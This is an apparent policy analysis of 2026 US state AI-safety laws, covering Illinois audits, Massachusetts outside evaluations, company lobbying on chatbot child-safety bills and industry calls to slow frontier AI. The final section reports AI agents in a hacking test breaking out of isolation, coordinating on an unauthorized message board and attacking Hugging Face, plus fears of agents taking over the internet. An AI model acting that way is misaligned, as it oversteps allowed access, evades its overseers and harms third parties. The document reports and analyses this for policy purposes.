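TechNet's representative, Ninia Linero, told a committee on May 20 that the bill would require private actors to make "highly subjective determinations" about AI safety without established national standards, certifications or clear regulatory guardrails. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reported that some industry groups contested the audit.

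Much of an auditor's work under SB 315 would not be very subjective. The auditor would check whether the company published a transparency report before releasing the model, ran the tests it promised in its framework, and took the steps it had said it would take if a model crossed one of its risk thresholds. An auditor can answer these questions from records and interviews. The law does not require the auditor to judge whether the model is safe or whether the framework is a good one.

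Some of the questions require the auditor's judgment: whether a developer has "substantially complied" and which deviations are "material". Financial auditors often make similar decisions, but they rely on detailed standards that took decades to develop. SB 315 requires AI auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and none exist yet for frontier safety frameworks. TechNet was right about this gap, which Bullock also noticed.

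Developers could make their safety commitments easier to audit by writing them more precisely. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) quotes a commitment of a kind that several companies have made, "we may also solicit external expert input", and points out that nobody can meaningfully audit it. A promise to have two outside biologists test each new model would leave the auditor much less to interpret. But the audit gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague, because a precise promise is easier to break and breaking it can cost $1 million. The state would probably have to set a minimum level of detail to prevent this.

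If TechNet wanted standards in place before audits began, its objection was to a provision of the bill, because Illinois could have let an agency write them. If TechNet would accept only national standards, which Illinois cannot issue, its objection was to the forum. The bill's 2028 start partly addressed the first concern. The NYU Stern center argued that the delay gave developers and auditors enough time to prepare, and that the law would create demand for the missing expertise. It also suggested that the emergency management agency publish non-binding guidance on what an adequate audit involves.

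### Developers against their trade associations

NetChoice, CCIA and Chamber of Progress also opposed SB 315, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. They called the audit premature, saying there were no certified auditors, established methods or agreed safety standards. The bill still passed the House unanimously, and five senators voted against it.

TechNet opposed the bill even though two of its members, OpenAI and Anthropic, had endorsed it. Both had joined TechNet by 2024 and were among the developers the bill most affected. Other members may have worried that audit requirements would spread from frontier models to the ordinary AI products they sell. Google, whose executives helped run TechNet, opposed an outside-review requirement in Massachusetts later that year, but that does not prove it was responsible for TechNet's position in Illinois.

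The endorsement was a change of position for Anthropic. In 2024, its chief executive's largest remaining doubt about SB 1047 was about the audits. But those auditors would have judged whether a developer had taken reasonable care, under rules written by the state. Auditors under SB 315 mainly check whether a developer kept its own promises, which is much closer to what Anthropic proposed in 2024.

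Representative Daniel Didech, who sponsored SB 315 in the House, had already proposed a yearly audit in his 2025 bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (2025). That bill also included a public risk assessment every 90 days. The 2026 law kept the audit but not the 90-day assessments.

SB 315 began in February as the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3261* (2026), which covered large chatbot providers as well as frontier developers. It would have required both to publish a plan for public safety and child protection. Munis reported that it would also have made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. The law that Pritzker signed contains none of these provisions.

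Anthropic had supported SB 3261 with the child-safety duties included, so its support did not depend on that cut. OpenAI announced its support in May, when the bill dealt only with catastrophic risk. The narrower scope may have made it easier for OpenAI to support the bill, but so might the bad publicity over SB 3444 the month before.

### Massachusetts: testing the models themselves

An Illinois-style audit can miss a dangerous model. Suppose a developer's framework promises to run a particular test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, and to withhold the model if it scores above 50%. An auditor would check whether the company ran the test, what the score was and what the company did about it. An evaluator would test the model itself, and might find that a model that scored 30% is dangerous when asked harder questions or when a dangerous request is split into harmless-looking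 pieces. The developer would still pass the audit because it followed its framework. A developer could also fail the audit because it forgot to test a model that an evaluator would find harmless.

Scott Wisor described the same limit when Pritzker signed SB 315. Wisor is policy director of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that helped shape the bill. He told Dougherty that a company could do everything in its framework and have the auditor confirm it, "and yet it's still a risky thing to have out in the world". He wanted outside evaluation of the risks to come next.

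Massachusetts senators proposed outside reviews less than three weeks later. Senator Barry Finegold's earlier bill, *An Act promoting economic development with emerging artificial intelligence models and safety* (Massachusetts Senate, 2025), had copied most of its safety duties from California's SB 53 and contained neither audits nor evaluations. By July 2026, a frontier AI chapter was part of a large economic development bill. On July 23, Senator Rush offered an amendment to add outside reviews, and the Senate passed the bill just after midnight, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026).

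Published accounts variously mention reviews every four months, every six months and every year. The amendment, the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), contains all three intervals, for different duties:

- Once a year, the developer must hire an outside auditor to check its compliance, as in Illinois.
- At least every 180 days, the developer must publish its own report on the catastrophic risks of its models. The report must cover any model that the company uses only internally if that model is much more capable than the ones it has released.
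- At least every 120 days, an outside evaluator must assess the models independently. The developer must also hire an evaluator within 30 days of publishing each risk report.

Under the last two schedules, a developer could need fewer evaluations if it published risk reports more often. A developer that published every 180 days would need about four evaluations a year, one after each report and one in between. If it published every 120 days, it would need only three, because a single evaluation after each report would satisfy both rules.

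| | Illinois audit | Massachusetts audit | Massachusetts evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | Did the developer follow the law and its own framework? | Same | How dangerous are the models, and is the developer's risk report sound? |
| How often | Yearly | Yearly | At least every 120 days |
| Duty begins | January 1, 2028 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Access | Materials reasonably necessary for the audit | Same | Those materials, the developer's most capable models, and answers to questions |
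| Who publishes the report | Developer | Developer | Evaluator |
| Independence | No financial interest in each other | No financial, operational or management dependence, certified in writing to the Attorney General | Same as the Massachusetts audit |

The evaluator would have to cover every category of catastrophic risk, consider whether the models could automate AI research, and say whether it disagreed with anything in the developer's risk report. A developer could divide the work among several evaluators. The state could not use the findings to stop a company from developing AI, according to *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026).

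The amendment also addresses TechNet's complaint about missing standards. The Attorney General would have to publish qualifications for evaluators, look into licensing them and, if the legislature provided money, help fund them. The Attorney General could also rate evaluators on the rigor of their work, which would discourage them from competing by being lenient. But the plan for these measures is not due until a year after the law takes effect, and the evaluations could start well before that. The first evaluators might have to work without the standards that the amendment treats as necessary. They might also have no risk report to review, since developers get 180 days to publish the first one. Moving the evaluations to 2028 would solve both problems.

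### What OpenAI and Google objected to

In its August letter warning of "fragmented oversight", OpenAI asked Massachusetts lawmakers to consider a yearly audit like the one in Illinois, according to PYMNTS. Google also opposed the AI provisions, while Anthropic supported them, The Information reported in *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. Google had registered no position of its own on SB 53 the year before. Anthropic called the proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country", and the advocacy groups Encode and Secure AI Project also supported it.

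Donnie Fowler, OpenAI's head of US state policy, told Ryan that the Illinois audit was like an annual car inspection, which checks that the brake lights and windshield wipers work. He compared the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and putting it back together every few months.

The comparison to a car inspection makes the Illinois audit sound more thorough than it is. An Illinois auditor checks whether the company tested its product as it had promised to, but doesn't examine the product itself. The Massachusetts evaluation is more like an inspection, because someone other than the developer examines the product. Fowler made a better point about the effort involved. Serious testing for biological or cyber risks takes time and scarce specialists, and the amendment would require tests for every category of risk three or four times a year, even if a developer had changed little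 since the last round.

OpenAI also warned that the reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect people against the risks lawmakers feared. The amendment does not require an evaluation before a release. Evaluation deadlines depend on the calendar and on the developer's own risk reports, so a company could release a model the day before an evaluator arrived. The reviews might still cause delays indirectly, by taking up the time of staff who also prepare releases, or by leading a company to postpone a release if it expected a critical report soon afterward. If that was the concern, OpenAI could have asked for less frequent evaluations, or for one per major new model. It asked instead for the Illinois rule, which would remove the evaluations.

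The dispute over evaluators extends beyond Massachusetts. LAist's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported that California and dozens of countries wanted mandatory AI audits, while lawmakers were still learning about the pitfalls.

The Massachusetts House had passed its version of the economic development bill by 148 votes to 2, with no frontier AI provisions, and Governor Maura Healey's original proposal had none either. On July 30, the two chambers appointed three senators, including Finegold, and three representatives to a conference committee to negotiate a single text. New legislative rules let such committees finish after the end of July, which had been the usual deadline (Healy (2026), *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore*).

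The committee had not agreed on a text by December 3. *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) reported that Representative Michlewitz, a House negotiator, thought lawmakers might not finish all 12 bills then in conference, while Senator Rodrigues was optimistic. The session ends on January 5, 2027, and any unfinished bills die then. The evaluation requirement could therefore fail without anyone voting against it, because of a disagreement about housing or taxes.

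At an Axios event in October, Finegold said that AI regulation should be a federal priority but that states should step in, according to *Massachusetts lawmaker says AI growth and guardrails can coexist* (Moberg, 2026). Anthropic's logo was on the event's backdrop. Anthropic's support for his proposal may be sincere and still help it commercially, since the company markets itself partly on safety, but the proposed evaluations would apply to Anthropic too.

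### Did OpenAI accept audits, or use Illinois as a limit?

OpenAI's record in 2026 could mean that the company came to accept outside checks on its work, or that it supports whatever the latest law requires so that it can oppose anything stricter.

The best evidence for the first reading is the timing of OpenAI's endorsement of SB 315. OpenAI had praised New York's RAISE Act only after Governor Hochul reached a deal to weaken it. In Illinois, it endorsed the bill's third-party audit requirement, which no other state had, before the final vote and while TechNet was still arguing against it. Transformer wrote that this appeared to be the first time OpenAI had endorsed third-party audits in a state bill.

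OpenAI then asked for more than Illinois required. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that in September a top OpenAI executive endorsed a plan for mandatory third-party safety reviews. The same month, Lehane's (2026) *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* called for mandatory national safety rules. These included common methods for independent assessment and "mandatory alignment-evaluation gates before deployment", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. A developer would have to pass such a gate before releasing a model. That is stricter than anything in the Massachusetts amendment, which lets the release go ahead. A company that only wanted to cap its duties at the Illinois level would have had little reason to suggest such a gate, unless it expected Congress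 not to act.

On the second reading, OpenAI supported SB 315 because it could become the model for every other state. In May, *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (Bordelon, 2026) reported in Politico that OpenAI's Lehane was persuading Democratic-led states to pass laws that would advance his plan for a national framework. On July 15, eight days before the Massachusetts amendment, Lehane (2026) urged states in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* to pass laws that "mirror one another". He considered three elements essential: safety frameworks with public risk assessments, incident reports and independent audits. He warned of "policy creep" beyond these, and said states should not have to conduct "highly technical reviews" that federal experts could do better.

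OpenAI says it wants state laws to be consistent. Fowler said that inconsistency "doesn't mean safer. It just means confusion". But OpenAI supported SB 315 in May even though it differed from the California and New York laws, so a wish for consistency cannot fully explain why the company opposed the Massachusetts rules in August. Those rules also would not have conflicted with the Illinois ones. Senator Rush's amendment repeats the Illinois audit almost word for word and adds the evaluations to it, so a developer could prepare for both audits together.

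A more convincing explanation is that OpenAI wants states to check documents and the federal government to test models. Lehane's July essay proposed roughly this division, with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation playing the central role in testing. This explanation fits OpenAI's support for SB 315, its opposition in Massachusetts and its September requests to Congress. If it is right, OpenAI's objection on evaluations is about which level of government should require them, as Kwon's was in 2024, but this time the company named duties it wanted Congress to impose.

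That explanation has two weaknesses. Massachusetts would have left the testing to private evaluators, who could be the same people a federal law would use. And in September OpenAI backed a California bill on independent evaluation, so it does not object to all state involvement in the subject. Fortune (2026) quoted an expert who thought that OpenAI's request for a stronger California law might also create an obstacle for competitors.

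Both readings can be true. OpenAI's acceptance of compliance audits looks real, since it supported them early and has done so repeatedly, but it has also used the Illinois law to argue against evaluations in Massachusetts. If Congress adjourns without passing any testing requirement, OpenAI will have to choose between supporting state requirements for evaluations and keeping evaluations voluntary. That choice would be better evidence of its views on evaluation than another endorsement of audits.

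### Citing one state's law against a stronger bill

Tech:NYC used this tactic before OpenAI did. In 2025, it asked New York to adopt a framework like California's in place of the stricter RAISE Act, and Hochul largely did so. The argument appeals to governors and legislative leaders because they can adopt a law that has already passed elsewhere and has known industry support, and can say they regulated AI without creating a patchwork of state laws. Illinois lawmakers estimated that their state, California and New York make up about 40% of the US AI market, which makes a shared standard more valuable to companies and harder for a fourth state to depart from.

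But one state's decision to stop at audits is not evidence that the next state should. When OpenAI recommended Illinois's audits to Massachusetts, Illinois had not tried evaluations, and its audits will not begin until 2028. Wisor, who helped with the Illinois law, regarded evaluation as the next step. A legislator who hears that another state's law is the right model can ask what is wrong with the extra provision, since an amendment may be able to fix it, for example if the start date comes before the standards.

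OpenAI recommended a yearly audit to Massachusetts in writing, so it can no longer easily argue that one is unworkable. The law that the industry holds up as the model has also become stricter. In late 2025 it was California's, which has no audit. By August 2026, OpenAI was citing Illinois's, which requires one. It could do so only because Illinois legislators kept the audit in their bill when TechNet, NetChoice, CCIA and Chamber of Progress all asked them to drop it.

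## Chatbot safety bills: companies drafting their own versions

Companies mostly reacted to legislators' text in the fights over frontier models, but some accepted the aim of protecting children who use chatbots and proposed their own wording. OpenAI introduced a California ballot measure, and Google sent Hawaii legislators line-by-line edits to a bill it supported.

Many of these bills concern companion chatbots, which are AI systems designed for sustained social conversation. *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) counted 11 states with chatbot laws by June 2026, and a bill in Hawaii was awaiting the governor's signature. The laws impose similar duties and differ most in which chatbots they cover.

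### Two California bills

In October 2025, Governor Newsom signed one bill on companion chatbots, Senator Steve Padilla's SB 243, and vetoed another, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1064.

SB 243 requires the operator of a companion chatbot to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must disclose that the chatbot is AI. When the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user every three hours to take a break, and take "reasonable measures" against sexually explicit images. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026).

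AB 1064 would have prohibited companies from making a companion chatbot available to anyone under 18 if it was "foreseeably capable" of certain harmful behavior, such as encouraging self-harm or violence or engaging in sexually explicit exchanges. An operator could comply with SB 243 by taking reasonable precautions, but AB 1064 would have required even a careful operator to keep minors away from a chatbot if such behavior was still foreseeable.

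An earlier version of the bill also covered chatbots that could foreseeably attempt to provide therapy or cause a harmful emotional attachment, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)*. The Senate then cut several provisions and types of product that had drawn opposition, as the California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) records.

### What the industry said about AB 1064

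CCIA (2025), CalChamber and TechNet asked Newsom for a veto in a letter on September 19. They thanked the legislature for the amendments and said they had proposed wording throughout the session.

CCIA spent most of the letter criticizing the definition of a companion chatbot. To qualify, a system had to simulate a sustained humanlike relationship and do three things: remember earlier interactions to personalize later ones, ask unprompted "emotion-based" questions, and sustain a dialogue about matters personal to the user. CCIA argued that most chatbots keep some context and will discuss personal matters if asked. It also said that "emotion-based" was undefined, so a bot that asked whether a user needed anything might qualify.

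The missing definition was a fault that one sentence could have fixed. But CCIA considered the conditions one at a time, although a chatbot had to meet all of them and also simulate a relationship to be covered. Its example of a tech support bot was also poor, since CCIA had already acknowledged in the letter that the bill excluded customer service bots.

Chamber of Progress made a broader claim. Its chief executive, Adam Kovacevich, said, "You'd be hard-pressed to find an AI tool that doesn't fit that definition," according to Tech Policy Press' *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills*. The definition in the final text would not have covered a translation program that doesn't ask users about their feelings. The American Innovators Network, which also campaigned against the RAISE Act, used Kovacevich's argument in its advertisements.

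CCIA had a stronger argument about foreseeability. Some users will always try to get around a chatbot's restrictions, and some children will claim to be adults. CCIA predicted that developers would withhold chatbots from California unless they could check every user's age, and such checks reduce privacy for adults too. No developer can promise that a language model will never give a harmful answer, so a ban based on what a chatbot is capable of could have kept minors from using chatbots with good safeguards.

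Newsom gave much the same reason for his veto, saying the restrictions were so broad that they might unintentionally amount to a total ban on minors using these tools. Wording closer to SB 243's "reasonable measures" might have met that concern. But Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) reported that it was unclear which changes would satisfy him and that his office did not respond to a request for comment.

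Critics also told Axios that the bill would have required chatbots to be factually accurate, leaving companies and regulators to decide what was true. The disputed language was narrower than that. It concerned chatbots that put "validation of the user's beliefs" ahead of accuracy, not those that made errors for other reasons. A court would still sometimes have had to decide what the accurate answer was.

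CCIA's weakest argument was its warning that California could lose $2.7 billion to $40 billion a year in tax revenue. The estimate is based on a scenario in which the bill effectively bans most practical uses of AI, or limits them to a small group of users, and the state therefore misses out on most of AI's economic benefits. A bill about minors and companion chatbots would have been very unlikely to do that.

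### The rival ballot measures

Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy organization that sponsored AB 1064, blamed the bill's veto on a "relentless multimillion-dollar pressure campaign" in *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025). In November 2025 the group's founder, Jim Steyer, filed a ballot initiative to restore the protections. OpenAI responded with a competing initiative.

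Senator Steve Padilla accused OpenAI of trying to "hijack" his chatbot law, SB 243. According to his office's *Senator Padilla Condemns OpenAI Effort to Stifle Chatbot Protections*, the company's measure copied the law's language but would have required a two-thirds vote in both houses to add further chatbot protections. Padilla had intended SB 243 as a first step and was already preparing amendments on age verification and sexual content.

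Padilla was complaining about who could change the rules later, since the duties came from his own bill. The California legislature can amend an ordinary statute by majority vote. It generally cannot amend a law that voters have passed unless the measure allows it, so any initiative, including one from Common Sense Media, makes later changes harder. But OpenAI's measure would have added little to what SB 243 already required, while making those existing duties harder to strengthen. That makes Padilla's charge persuasive even without proof of OpenAI's motives.

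In January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media agreed to combine their efforts in a single measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Advocacy groups objected in an open letter that the measure would shield AI companies from liability and undermine age verification. Critics also wanted the legislature to handle the matter.

After Common Sense Media met with opponents in February, the two organizations put the measure on hold and turned to the legislature. This removed the problem Padilla had identified, because a later legislature could strengthen an ordinary statute by majority vote.

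OpenAI also pledged $10 million to a new group, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition, and as of April it was the group's only funder. Some child safety organizations said they had not known how deeply OpenAI was involved when the coalition asked them to endorse its priorities, and at least two withdrew after they found out. The priorities were fairly uncontroversial, but an organization would still want to know who was funding the coalition before endorsing them, because the coalition could later use the organization's name in negotiations over the details.

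The abandoned measure became the starting point for two bills, AB 2023 and Padilla's SB 1119. Both would require much more than SB 243. Operators would have to assess the risks to children, hire independent auditors every year, and limit a child to one hour per conversation and two hours a day unless a parent changed the setting. Children who suffered actual harm could sue.

The Senate passed SB 1119 39–0. A coalition led by CalChamber opposed both AB 2023 and SB 1119 unless they were amended, calling their duties too prescriptive, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2023 (Wicks)* (2026) and its later analysis of SB 1119. OpenAI had helped write a framework, but neither OpenAI nor the trade associations controlled what legislators added to it.

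### Google and the bills in six states

Early in 2026, legislators in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska considered chatbot bills that closely resembled an Oregon law and one another. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* found that they differed from Oregon's law in similar ways. All but Georgia's exempted chatbots inside another service. The bills restricted lawsuits by victims, and some left enforcement entirely to the attorney general. They also limited the extra duties for children to cases where the company knew or was reasonably certain that a user was a minor, or the minor had an account.

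Google supported the bills in Arizona, Hawaii and Nebraska. Marjorie Connolly of the Tech Oversight Project accused technology lobbyists of supplying "full bill text and amendments" and using other groups to create the appearance of local support. Google and the bills' sponsors did not answer Transformer's questions about the exemptions or Google's role. Koustubh Bagchi of Chamber of Progress, whose members include Google and OpenAI, said he had seen no model bill but that Google was "consistent on what they want to see" when it worked with lawmakers on particular provisions. The bills' similarities suggest a common source but do not show who wrote it.

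In Nebraska, a representative of Google testified for LB 1185 in February, and the Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement LB1185* (2026) lists no opponents. The Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 1185* (2026) applied to services that "primarily" simulate human conversation. As introduced, it exempted several kinds of product:

- a feature within another program that is not itself a conversational AI service;
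- a tool designed to give answers on a narrow topic;
- a product designed and marketed mainly for businesses;
- a voice assistant for a consumer device.

Only the attorney general could sue. Penalties started at $1,000 per violation but could not exceed $500,000 per operator. That maximum is small for a company with millions of young users, though the attorney general could also seek actual damages. The Nebraska Legislature later put the chatbot act into a broader bill, *Legislative Bill 525* (2026), which the governor approved on April 14.

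Google explained its reasons most fully in Hawaii. In its testimony on SB 3001, it endorsed rules against sexual content, romantic personas and reward schemes for minors. It said legislation could create a "responsibility floor" for the industry, and described safeguards of this kind it already used for its Gemini chatbot. The legislature published Google's testimony with *Testimony of the Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs* (2026).

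Google then asked to change the definition to exclude AI systems integrated into social media platforms and other applications, which the bill covered. Its examples were Google Maps, which uses AI to suggest places to visit, and Google Docs, where Gemini can summarize a long document.

Those features need no hourly reminder to take a break. But an exemption for everything inside another program could also cover AI features in a search engine, or an open-ended chatbot in a social media app, where many children might use it. In July 2026, Common Sense Media concluded that Google's AI search functions posed an "unacceptable risk" to children (Grabenstein, 2026, *Google's AI search features pose 'unacceptable risk' to children, new report finds*). Companies will dispute the rating because Common Sense Media campaigns for stricter rules, but its report shows that the concern extends beyond standalone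 chatbots.

Google also wanted to exclude people who use a chatbot without an account, saying that the bill's requirements could be met only for logged-in users. That may be true of parental controls, but not of crisis referrals, since a chatbot can show a hotline number to an anonymous visitor. Google itself said that its self-harm protocol applied to users regardless of age.

The final text, the Hawaii State Legislature's *Relating to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), included some of what Google had requested. It ruled out private lawsuits and defined a user as someone with an account. It did not give companies the extra year to prepare that Google wanted. Google had asked for reminders every three hours, as in California, but the legislature required them hourly unless the operator displayed a permanent notice. The legislature also dropped the broad definition that Google had tried to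 edit, and limited the bill to "AI companions". CCIA (2026) had opposed the bill in April, while the legislature was still considering it.

### One assistant under four definitions

Suppose a 15-year-old has an account with a general-purpose AI assistant, and the company knows her age. She mostly uses it for homework, but some nights she tells it she is lonely. It remembers earlier conversations and replies warmly, but it never brings up personal subjects itself. The company offers the same assistant as a separate app and as a button inside a photo-sharing app.

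| Definition | Separate app | Inside the photo-sharing app |
|---|---|---|
| SB 243: able to meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship | Probably covered | Probably covered |
| AB 1064 and Hawaii's final text: simulates a relationship and, among other things, asks unprompted emotional questions | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |
| Hawaii's earlier text: primarily simulates conversation, including when integrated into another application | Probably covered | Probably covered |
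| Nebraska's LB 1185, as introduced: primarily simulates conversation, but not as a feature within another program | Probably covered | Probably exempt |

The last two definitions use mostly the same words, but Hawaii's earlier text expressly included systems "integrated into" another application, while Nebraska's exempted a "feature within" one. That difference determines whether the company owes the girl any protection when she opens the assistant from the photo-sharing app, even though its replies would be the same in either place.

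Under the Hawaii legislature's final definition, by contrast, an assistant inside another app might count as an AI companion if the company made it begin conversations by asking whether a user still felt lonely. If it never asked, it might fall outside the law, even if the user came to depend on it heavily.

Hawaii's three conditions are almost identical to those in AB 1064, which CCIA said might cover effectively all chatbots. On the more natural reading, Hawaii's conditions cover fewer general-purpose assistants than the definition in the Nebraska bill that Google supported. A company may therefore protect more of its own products by supporting a broad definition that includes the right exemption than by demanding a narrow definition.

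Exemptions also create uncertainty about which chatbots the rules cover. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) pointed out that one chatbot can provide customer support and also hold broader conversations. A math tutoring chatbot that answers a student's questions about depression raises the same problem under Nebraska's exemption for narrow topics.

### Accepting a duty and narrowing who must obey it

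Google's testimony was a real but limited concession. The company endorsed specific duties in a specific bill, and those duties would have applied to its own main chatbot. But it accepted them only for certain products and only for users with accounts. Saying that Google "supported chatbot safety legislation" omits these limits, which are the part of its position that matters most to a child using an embedded chatbot.

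Legislators could reasonably have narrowed the bill by exempting features that only handle the host program's own content or functions. That would have spared most of what Google described in Maps and Docs, while an open-ended chatbot inside a social media app would still have had to follow the rules. Google's proposed deletion would have removed the explicit coverage of both kinds of feature.

The bills also shifted duties between companies. Hawaii's final text and LB 1185 both protected the developer of an AI model from liability if a third party's chatbot built on that model broke the rules. Google would be responsible for its own Gemini app but not for another company's chatbot that ran on Gemini. Aidgentic, a small automation agency, told the Hawaii hearing that this was backwards, because small businesses can't repair flaws in models that Google, OpenAI or Anthropic trained. Large developers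 are better placed to fix the underlying model, but Aidgentic overstated the difficulty. An operator can add its own filters and crisis messages, and most of the duties on harmful content required only reasonable measures.

OpenAI's earlier support for an Illinois bill with a liability shield raised a similar question. In both cases, a list of the products, users and lawsuits that the bill would leave out is more informative than the company's endorsement of safety duties.

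### The case for company drafting

Companies know how their products work, and legislators often do not. Google told Hawaii that one provision of SB 3001 duplicated another and was not technically feasible, because its products give no response once they identify a prohibited prompt or output. An engineer could quickly confirm or refute that. A clear law also helps businesses that want to comply. *Support Nebraska Business with LB 1185* (2026), a guest editorial in Silicon Prairie News, argued that a young industry needs certainty and that LB 1185 would provide it without burdensome rules.

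A badly drafted law can also leave children unprotected if a court strikes it down. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, criticized many of the nearly 100 state chatbot bills for relying on "nebulous definitions of 'harm'". Hawaii's attorney general raised a similar concern about SB 3001, warning that terms such as "sexually objectify" and "simulate emotional dependence" were undefined and might violate the Constitution. The legislature then defined the first and dropped the second.

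But LB 1185, which Google supported, also prohibited statements that "simulate emotional dependence" without defining the phrase, the kind of vagueness that CCIA had criticized in AB 1064. In Hawaii, the proposal to fix this kind of vagueness came from a government lawyer.

Three consumer groups, the Consumer Federation of America, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and Fairplay, published their own model bill in January 2026. *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026) draws on existing laws and proposals where possible and aims to survive a constitutional challenge. Legislators can compare such a bill with a company's version clause by clause, and can ask the company's engineers what is feasible without letting them decide which of their products the law will cover.

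## Calls to slow AI development in 2026 and the bills that followed

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. On July 28, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*). California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. By then, the heads of several AI companies had called for slower development.

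### Amodei's September call

On September 12, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay asking developers to slow the growth of their models' abilities. He gave two reasons. The first was recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing share of the work of building the next generation of AI. He thought this had sped up since about that summer and could advance faster than developers' ability to understand and control their models. The second was the Hugging Face break-in. It did little damage, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, just as badly behaved, could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He added that milder incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

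He proposed three steps:

- Each frontier developer would give a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
- Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government help where the law made agreement difficult.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and called on governments to require it of other companies. Amodei did not want developers to stop training models. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them.

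Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed Amodei's call (Wheatley, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, 2026). In his newsletter post *AI*, Parekh (2026) adds Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft, and writes that all four agreed within hours. They supported slower progress and a general plan. Until November, Amodei did not say how long a delay should last, so their September statements are not evidence that any of them would accept a particular delay or a law requiring one.

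Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed. "Run as fast as you can," he said at a conference that week, according to a Guardian report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). Nvidia sells the chips that developers train their models on, so a slowdown could reduce its sales.

### The November outline

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned the call into an outline for legislation. Parekh summarizes its five parts, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

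- **Risk assessments.** A developer would assess the risks whenever a frontier model began training or internal use, as well as at release, and would disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and audits.** The government or licensed outside bodies would test models, with power to block both releases and internal training.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders would work inside the companies, much as bank supervisors do.
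- **A waiting period.** A developer would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Amodei suggested 60 to 90 days.
- **Capability thresholds.** A developer could not train or deploy a model beyond a certain level of ability without matching gains in safety and security.

In 2024, Anthropic objected to letting California sue over an inadequate safety plan before any harm had occurred. By 2026, Amodei wanted a government to be able to stop a model while it was still in training. He also conceded most of the argument about which government should act. He wrote that any federal bill should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

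Amodei announced several voluntary steps at the same time. Anthropic would wait 14 days after training any model that advanced the frontier before using it to make future models more capable, though safety and security staff could use it immediately. It had also delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Amodei called the steps experiments, so Anthropic could drop them.

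The 14-day wait is much shorter than the one Amodei wants in law. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the gap to pressure from investors to keep pace with other companies. Olle Häggström, who wanted the car to stop, had earlier compared Amodei's proposal to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometers per hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he wrote that 85 would have been more accurate than 50.

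The difference adds up over several models. Häggström supposed that there might be six more generations of models between the start of full self-improvement and extremely capable AI. Six waits of 14 days would total 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months. The real delay would be shorter in both cases, because the company could keep doing research with its previous model during each wait.

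Anthropic has a reasonable defense. If it alone waited 90 days, it could lose its lead to a competitor, and the industry might slow very little. A law would make every covered company wait, so this defense works only if Anthropic supports such a law when a legislature considers one.

### The charge of regulatory capture

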